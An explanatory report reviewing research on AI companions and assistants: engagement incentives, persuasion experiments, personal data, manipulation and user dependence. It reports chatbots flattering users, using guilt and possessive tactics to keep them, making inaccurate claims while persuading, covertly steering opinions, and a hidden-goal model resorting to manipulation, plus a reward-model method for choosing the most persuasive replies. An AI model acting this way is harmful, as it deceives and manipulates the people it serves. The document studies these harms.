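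The audit also doesn't show that anyone at these companies wrote the lines. A model playing a possessive character may produce them without being instructed to, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai. The companies are still responsible for what they leave in place. The apps used these tactics on new users or in fresh conversations, so they depended on a friend-like persona, not on stored facts about the person.

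### The Microsoft memo

Companies that sell assistants rather than companions may also want to create habits. In an internal memo leaked to the news site 404 Media in June 2026, a Microsoft vice-president said the team's goal was to "make people addicted" to Scout, the company's new AI assistant. According to *Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026), Satya Nadella, the chief executive, then told staff that this was "absolutely a non goal" and that Microsoft was trying to do the opposite. Frank Shaw, the head of communications, said the aim was to give people time back, not increase their screen time.

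People in the software business often use "addictive" loosely to mean popular, so the memo is evidence of one team's ambitions, but not of any particular feature or harm. Nadella's response became public only because of the leak, so it is hard to know how firmly the company would otherwise have enforced it. Battelle notes that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies. If the vice-president meant "addictive" seriously, the memo suggests that a company can want people hooked for reasons other than selling advertisements.

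### Finished tasks and returning users

Nadella's position also makes commercial sense. A firm buying an assistant for its accounts department will pay more for one that needs ten minutes of an employee's attention than for one that needs an hour. Meta promotes Muse partly by saying that it keeps working after the user closes the app. Platforms don't sell feeds this way, because users aren't paying to get a task done sooner.

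AI companies have also published rules against fostering reliance. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming, but not reliance that works against the person's interests. Outsiders can hold a company to such rules, but the rules don't guarantee how its models will behave. OpenAI's GPT-4o update was sycophantic even though the Model Spec already told models not to be.

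One of OpenAI's promises about advertising is that it does not "optimize for time spent". The Advisor Perspectives column considered this the hardest of those promises to keep. But OpenAI could keep it and still encourage dependence, because a dependent person may make many short visits. In August 2025 the company said it cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about time or clicks, and that it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. It regularly publicises its number of weekly users, which counts a dependent user the same as someone who returns to translate letters.

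The measures OpenAI cites for its advertisements have a similar weakness. In March 2026 the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that people rarely dismissed the advertisements, but it gave no figures. People may leave an advertisement alone because they haven't noticed it. Trust can also rise for bad reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more when it flattered them. A more informative test would be the one Allcott and colleagues used for social media, which offered people a tool to limit their own use and measured how many kept it switched on.

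## How persuasive is AI, and how much does knowing the user add?

A company that earns a fee on purchases cares more about what people decide after talking to its chatbot than about how long they talk. Political campaigns and scammers also want to influence people's decisions. Experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds, sometimes by a lot. It is less clear how often this happens in everyday use, or how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it knows about the user.

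### What made chatbots persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of the subject, covering 19 models and 707 issues. It drew 76,977 responses from British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical one shifted ratings about 9 points further than in a control group that had no such conversation.

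Conversations persuaded people more than written messages did. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people by 10.5, or 52% more. For GPT-4o, the advantage was 41%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

They also tested what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. The table shows how many points each change added. The rows come from different models and experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

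| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal data | 0.4 |

The personal data was the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it, plus, in some tests, nine further details such as age, gender and party. The researchers put this information into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included it, or used it to select replies. No method added more than one point in any experiment. On average, personal data added 0.43 points to the 8.5-point effect of a chatbot without it, making the chatbot about 5% more persuasive. The study was large enough to show that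 the gain is real but small.

Post-training mattered more than model size. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably comes from how OpenAI trained the later one, though the company has not published the details. In their 2025 preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind, rather than which one people would like. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Anyone can download that Llama model and run it on a laptop, so a political group could copy the method without a large AI company's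 permission.

The researchers gave the chatbots eight strategies, and the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. Some methods from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasiveness, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between set-ups.

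The chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up increased its false claims but not its effect on opinions. Still, someone who hears 22 claims in one conversation, about seven of them false, has little chance of checking them all, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.

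### Why studies of personal data disagree

Some other experiments appear to show much larger gains from personal data, often because they compare different things. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West had people debate an assigned topic online against GPT-4 or another person. In half of the set-ups, the opponent could see basic details about the participant, such as age, education and politics. The preprint covered 820 people. In the version published in 2025, GPT-4 with these details raised the odds of people moving towards its side by 81.2%, enough to turn an even chance into a 64% chance.

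The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters who had no personal details, so it combines the effect of the details with any advantage GPT-4 had without them. GPT-4 without the details did not reliably beat the humans, which suggests that the details helped, but that comparison does not directly measure how much. Some later research overlooks this, including *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which cites the figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data and infers a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

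*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes another case where adding a comparison group changed the conclusion. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which a chatbot tailored its political arguments to each participant. When they analysed the conversations afterwards, tailoring looked like the chatbot's most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment that included a group given untailored arguments, and found no significant difference between tailored and untailored arguments.

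The evidence from AI-written advertisements has a similar weakness, because it compares different kinds of people who saw the same advertisement. For *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness to new experiences or in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. They showed these and human-written advertisements to 400 people. Those high in openness rated their interest in buying at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the AI's "openness" advertisement, compared with 3.69 among everyone else who saw it. The "neuroticism" advertisement did slightly worse among anxious people than among others, but not significantly so. If people who like novelty are keener on new phones in general, they would have given higher ratings whatever the advertisement said. The Facebook campaigns by Matz and colleagues, despite their other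 problems, showed each audience both versions of an advertisement.

Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on about 3,700 Americans, half of whom heard arguments about immigration and half about schools. Participants received a generic message, received a message based on their characteristics and beliefs, or had one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. Each approach generally changed opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither personal data nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message.

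The experiments by Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so their result is consistent with the gain of 0.43 points from personal data that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The two studies may also agree about conversation. If a message moves people by 3 points and a conversation is 41% to 52% more persuasive, the conversation adds only 1.2 to 1.6 points, which is close to the limit of what Argyle and colleagues could detect. In addition, one of their two types of conversation was a "motivational interview", in which the chatbot asked people to reflect on their own views and gave them no new arguments. It was often the least effective of the four approaches, as one would expect if persuasion depends mainly on information.

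Two donation experiments by the same researchers produced different results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked Americans to divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading a short social media post about each charity. Some posts were generic, some were aimed at people of the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were deliberately aimed at a different kind of person.

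In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, each personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus on average and each generic post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Both experiments used the same AI-written posts, but the second used new human-written ones, this time by people writing for others like themselves, which may have improved the tailoring. But the data do not show that personalisation helped human-written posts more than AI-written ones, so the different results could also be due to chance.

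Readers did not rate personalised AI posts as more persuasive than generic AI posts in either experiment. They rated AI posts aimed at the wrong kind of person as less persuasive, at 4.55 out of 7 in the second experiment, compared with 4.94 for generic ones. A chatbot that misjudges its user may therefore lose more persuasiveness than it would have gained by judging correctly.

Most of this research used broad categories such as age and party, which are a poor guide to what would change a particular person's mind. Experiments by Matz and colleagues with ChatGPT and psychological profiles suggest that richer information might make more difference. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) used signals that people cannot easily hide. Twenty-four volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with GPT-4 Turbo, which received their heart rate and pupil size in some conversations.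 People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with these signals and 12 of 46 without them.

That is a large difference, but the study was very small. The chatbot that received the signals also had instructions, which the other version lacked, to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked fewer questions and made more statements, so the change in style may have mattered more than the signals.

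Profiles may also add little in a conversation because people reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk. Someone who opposes a new bypass because it would cut through their allotment will probably say so by the second message, and a chatbot without a profile can respond to that as well as one with a profile. But the small gain from personal data in these experiments came from opinions, reasons and demographic details collected in a survey. None of the experiments gave a model anything like a year of someone's private conversations, so they don't show what a chatbot could do with a memory of the user's debts, arguments and fears.

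### Against expert human persuaders

A 9-point shift is easier to judge when compared with what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants exchanged typed messages with a persuader without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The paper was first released in June 2026 and has since been extended with a follow-up survey.

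The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and earned bonuses for persuading people. Forty-three of the debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their conversations. The researchers also recruited winners of an online persuasion tournament and professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

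| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI. Coaching led the debaters to make about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

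The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write replies of about 55 words at the debaters' pace, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. This supports the earlier finding that information matters more than psychological insight. The models had instructions to argue with information, and their lead was similar across nearly all the groups of people the researchers examined.

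Participants were poor at noticing false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims were equally strongly associated with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

The AI also increased donations to charity. Participants talked to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

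Most of these effects faded. In a survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When the donors received a new bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

The study compared the AI with human strangers who could only type, and its rules stopped people from pasting in prepared text. A doctor, an old friend or a salesperson in a shop might be more persuasive than those strangers. Participants were also paid for their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long arguing with a chatbot about government policy in their own time.

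### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used AI could bring over a summary of their preferences from their existing assistant. All participants had four weeks to get used to the new assistant before being randomly divided into three groups.

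For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It had instructions to raise the subject only when it fit naturally, for instance in a conversation about job losses. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

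The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which would correspond to about 1 percentage point in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, which would correspond to about 21 percentage points in the same vote.

The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to every group's version of the chatbot, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

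The 0.034 figure is an average over everyone in the covert group, including the 40% who never saw the message. If the campaign had no effect on those people, the average is:

0.034 = (0.60 × effect on people exposed) + (0.40 × 0)

effect on people exposed = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Velez and colleagues report a slightly higher figure of 0.068. They count only people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side and completed the final survey, and the share of people who did both was 51 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. On either calculation, the effect on people who received the message was less than a fifth of that of an open conversation. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign. Lack of exposure explains a factor of about 1.7 of this difference, and the weaker effect on those exposed explains the remaining factor of about 6.

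The covert message was probably weaker because it was short and incidental. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The covert message also had time to fade, since some people had last encountered the subject weeks before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. However, the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and these people may have differed from the rest.

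The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it any less during the study, but they were being paid at the time. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade people both effectively and secretly, because pushing harder would make the campaign easier to detect.

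In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, about seven weeks of the algorithmic feed moved some users' opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of the covert chatbot. The comparison is rough, since the experiments involved different issues and users, and nobody had set X's algorithm to promote a position. But a feed has more opportunities to introduce politics, because it can show political posts to people who only wanted to see football, while a chatbot that brings up politics in a conversation about football is easy to notice. The evidence so far gives no reason to think that an assistant is more effective than a feed at covert political influence.

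### Purchases, money and health

Few people discuss basic income with a chatbot. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.04% for abortion. When someone asks which pushchair to buy, a chatbot can recommend one without waiting for an opening or changing the subject, and the recommendation can take up most of the reply instead of a sentence or two.

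An earlier test in the same study gives some idea of what covert persuasion can do when the subject does come up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the later campaign, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. Even so, the effect was less than half that of the open conversation about basic income, though the topics differed.

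The field experiment also relied on cautious instructions to two existing models. A company that trained its own model could make it more persuasive, as the experiments with reward models show, or tilt its answers slightly on many subjects at once. Outsiders could look for such a tilt by asking the chatbot the same questions over time, although this would be harder if each user received a different answer. Because all three groups had the same personalisation features, the field experiment does not show whether knowing the users helped.

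There is less evidence on private decisions than on politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Akbulut and colleagues describe that study in their report on the five-day trial of personalised advice, and also cite research in which people were much less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

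Yazan and colleagues chose a decision on which nobody had a prior opinion. They told 407 people about an invented city that was planning flood barriers, and asked whether the city should approve a reserve budget that experts had recommended. A chatbot then gave everyone the same counterarguments. Some people got explanations that referred to their job or hobbies, some got a warm tone with praise and emojis, some got both and some got neither.

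The plain version was the most persuasive. Personal explanations and warmth each made the chatbot less persuasive when used alone, but together they made it about as persuasive as the plain version. In all four groups, most people who had initially approved the budget changed their minds. The personal explanations opened with a phrase such as "Let me explain it based on your background in" nursing or law, which some people may have found clumsy or intrusive. Every group heard the counterarguments from an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have given in as easily to a human critic.

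Most of these studies measure persuasion without separating fair arguments from manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious, but people could commit part of a real bonus to the one they chose.

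A third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal in both versions. The researchers instructed one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent information. They used another model to check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second, so the hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulation even without instructions to manipulate.

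| Subject | Compared with the cards | Effect of instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed opinions more and got more people to agree to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Investment | Both versions changed opinions more and got more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened existing preferences more often |
| Supplements | Only the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences | Reversed preferences more often |

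In politics, the first version manipulated people more than three times as often, with no detectable benefit. With supplements, manipulation did help. There, the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already held. A test of political persuasion could therefore miss a model's ability to manipulate people about their health. Results from India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

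The researchers work for Google DeepMind and tested their own company's model, but they have published their materials so that others can repeat the experiments. The comparison with cards cannot separate the effect of what the model said from the effect of having a conversation at all, so the comparison between the two versions of the model is more informative about manipulation. The study did not vary what the model knew about each person, so it does not show whether an appeal to fear works better when the chatbot already knows what someone is afraid of.

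## Do people become dependent on personalised AI systems?

A chatbot can change someone's mind in ten minutes, but dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so most experiments with chatbots are too short to detect it. One warning sign is that people increasingly want to use the chatbot but don't enjoy it more.

Psychologists distinguish "wanting" something from "liking" it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave every cigarette of the day and enjoy only the first. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether friendly chatbots can also separate wanting from liking. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran two randomised trials with 3,534 people in total.

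### Adjusting a chatbot's friendliness

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census, talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot had five versions, all using Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, confided in the user and showed an interest in the relationship.

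Kirk and colleagues made the model friendly by changing its internal calculations, because participants could easily have undone written instructions. In tests, models instructed to be friendly dropped about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale when a user asked them to be less friendly.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, known as activations. The researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message, one friendly and one cold. They used these to find a set of changes to the numbers, called a steering vector, that made friendly replies more likely. They then added a multiple of it at one layer of the model:

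new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The trial used λ values of −1 (coldest), −0.5, 0 (the model's usual behaviour), 0.5 and 1 (friendliest). Steered models barely changed when users asked them to be warmer or colder. In a separate test, 297 people confirmed that friendliness rose steadily with λ and that the replies remained coherent.

To get a rough idea of how friendly commercial models are, the researchers also had another model rate the friendliness of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Ratings rose by about one point a year on the ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28.

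Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional subjects or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either could or could not see their earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

### Liking faded and wanting grew

The table compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones. All the measures use scales from 0 to 100.

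| Measure | Friendly minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The friendly versions' lead shrank |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with friendly versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with friendly versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

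In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. A company that relied on users' first impressions would therefore greatly overestimate how much they would value a friendly chatbot a month later. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on preferences from single interactions, when friendliness is most appealing.

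The main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. It averaged 6.04 points higher with the friendly versions. It also rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, but mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access, so the trial doesn't show a steady build-up of attachment. Some people may also have been sad that the study was ending, but that would not explain why people with friendly chatbots were sadder on average.

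Using a friendly version of the AI for a month also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

These results all come from questionnaires. To measure behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the chatbot would be shut down, and let them either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. In the main trial, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (66 points against 36). People who had talked to the chatbot for a month had twice the odds of saying goodbye as those who had talked to it once, although participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials. But participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the friendly versions as a group than to the cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to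 the coldest version. The behavioural evidence that friendliness causes attachment is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a friendliness setting (λ) of 0.5, and people reacted against the friendliest version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. With addictive drugs, by contrast, a higher dose usually means more dependence. The result is not especially reassuring, because the typical commercial model of 2025 was already close to the setting with the largest effects.

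Some of the attachment may have come from the chatbot agreeing with people rather than from its friendliness, because steering the model towards friendliness also made it more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at a λ of 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of λ.

### The 23% with early signs of dependency

The researchers also looked at whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell during the month.

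| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed what Kirk and colleagues call "signals of dependency formation". This doesn't mean that friendly AI made 23% of people dependent, because the figure includes people who spent the month discussing policy with a cold chatbot. The classification also depends only on the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while their distress rose from 30 to 31 counts the same as someone with much larger changes.

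For every 11 people who discussed emotional subjects with a friendly chatbot, one more showed the pattern than if they had discussed policy with a cold one, a difference of about 9 percentage points. Given the reported odds ratio of 1.70, this implies that about 27% of the first group and 18% of the second showed the pattern. So about two-thirds of those who showed it in the first group would probably have done so anyway.

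Friendliness alone produced one extra case per 23 people, or about 4 percentage points. This result comes from a test for an increase only, and would have had borderline statistical significance in a test that also allowed for a decrease.

### Better moods but no better health

Separation distress would matter less if the chatbots were making people's lives better, since people miss good friends too. Friendly versions improved people's mood by an average of 2.5 points more per conversation than cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month.

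The effect did not extend to health. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the trial. The friendly and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (SD) either way. That rules out a difference as large as the 0.09 SD improvement in well-being that people got from leaving Facebook for four weeks. There was also no detectable difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social contact.

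Discussing emotional matters left people with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) at the end of the month than discussing policy did. The emotional group did about as well as people in the other trial who had only one conversation, while the policy group did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. This explanation is tentative because participants were not randomly divided between the two trials. The model was also a general-purpose one rather than a therapy chatbot.

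The results fit one part of the definition of dependence, a growing desire with no matching benefit, but they do not show the other part, an inability to control use. The researchers set how often people talked to the chatbot and paid them to take part, so the study could not test whether people who chose their own use would try to cut down and fail. Average results from the general population are also weak evidence about the most vulnerable users, including those whose deaths have led to lawsuits.

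### Friendliness mattered more than memory

The trial separately randomised who got a friendly chatbot, who discussed emotional subjects and who had a chatbot with memory, so the effects of the three can be compared.

| Outcome | Friendly chatbot | Emotional subjects | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
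| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |
| Emotional health | No significant effect | −0.06 SD | No significant effect |

Participants clearly noticed the memory feature, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without it. But memory did not detectably change the chatbot's appeal or people's health, and it shifted their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend only a fifth as much as friendliness did. On attachment, Kirk and colleagues write that memory "improved some markers of relational health" but mostly had no effect.

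One reason may be that a friendly manner makes people feel known. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one did. If so, switching off memory would do little to stop people from becoming attached to a friendly chatbot.

In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, giving the chatbot memory did not detectably make people feel closer to it either, but neither trial tested a chatbot with years of stored conversations.

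### Why heavier users fare worse

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, which people often cite as evidence that chatbots make users lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

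People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. This held even after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores. But they did not randomly assign how long each person used the chatbot, so the chatbot may not have caused these outcomes. For example, someone whose partner left them in the second week might talk to the chatbot more and still end the month lonelier, even if it helped. Adjusting for starting scores would not account for the breakup, because it happened later.

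The effects of the assigned conditions are also hard to interpret. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, though these advantages shrank or disappeared among heavier users. The voices also made people use the chatbot for longer. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for time therefore compares typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen users of text. If the keenest text users were also the loneliest, the voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect.

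Participants who discussed personal subjects scored lower on emotional dependence than those who could choose their subjects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points, but the comparison was with policy debates, and acting on the chatbot's advice counted as reliance. A person is more likely to act on advice about a quarrel with a sister than on a view about the House of Lords, so the two results may not conflict.

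Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Most participants showed little sign of dependence. After a week of use, their average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Smaller studies leave similar doubts. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) followed two groups of users. Signs of withdrawal rose by 18% in one group. In the other, people's sense that they had failed to cut down rose by 18%, an increase the first group did not show. When researchers test many measures in two groups, a few will often change by chance, so a result that appears in only one group needs to be replicated.

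Users of companion apps tend to show more signs of dependence, but researchers often recruit these users from places where enthusiasts gather. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a research review, describes a survey of 123 people from social media groups about companion chatbots. Those who felt they had a better relationship with their Replika companion also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal. The review suggests that chatbot design contributes to dependence, because some chatbots appear to need the user to come back every day and others reward frequent use with new features.

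In a larger study, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI and analysed conversations that some of them donated. People who used the app for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively and had little support from other people. But people with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so some companionship users probably had lower well-being before they started.

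### Relief tonight, loneliness next year

Companion apps can make people feel less lonely, at least briefly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that the apps help, since students who got nothing out of Replika would probably have stopped using it before the survey.

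Longer-term evidence is less favourable. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to an evidence summary published by an app maker, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), people who used social chatbots more became lonelier later, and lonelier people went on to use chatbots more.

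The short-term and long-term findings are compatible. Someone who feels lonely one evening may talk to an AI companion, feel better, and so not ring a friend. If they do this regularly for a year, they may end up with fewer friends.

Studies that follow the same people over time show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, which a single survey cannot do, but they don't prove that one caused the other. For example, retirement or a move to a new city could lead someone to try a companion app straight away and also make them lonelier over the following months.

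### When the companion changes or disappears

Some evidence of attachment comes from how people react to losing a chatbot. In early 2023, Replika removed erotic role play from its app. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes a study in which users on a Reddit forum responded with grief, anger and distress. The review compares these reactions to withdrawal, "even if not clinically diagnosable".

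General-purpose chatbots can provoke similar reactions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users mourned the older model. Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* quotes one as writing "I lost my only friend overnight" and another as saying the model had been like a mother to them. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers within days. Users' attachment can make it harder for a company to withdraw a model.

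These posts do not show how common such attachment is. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week that spring. If 10,000 of them were distraught, they could have filled the forums for weeks, but they would have been only one user in 50,000.

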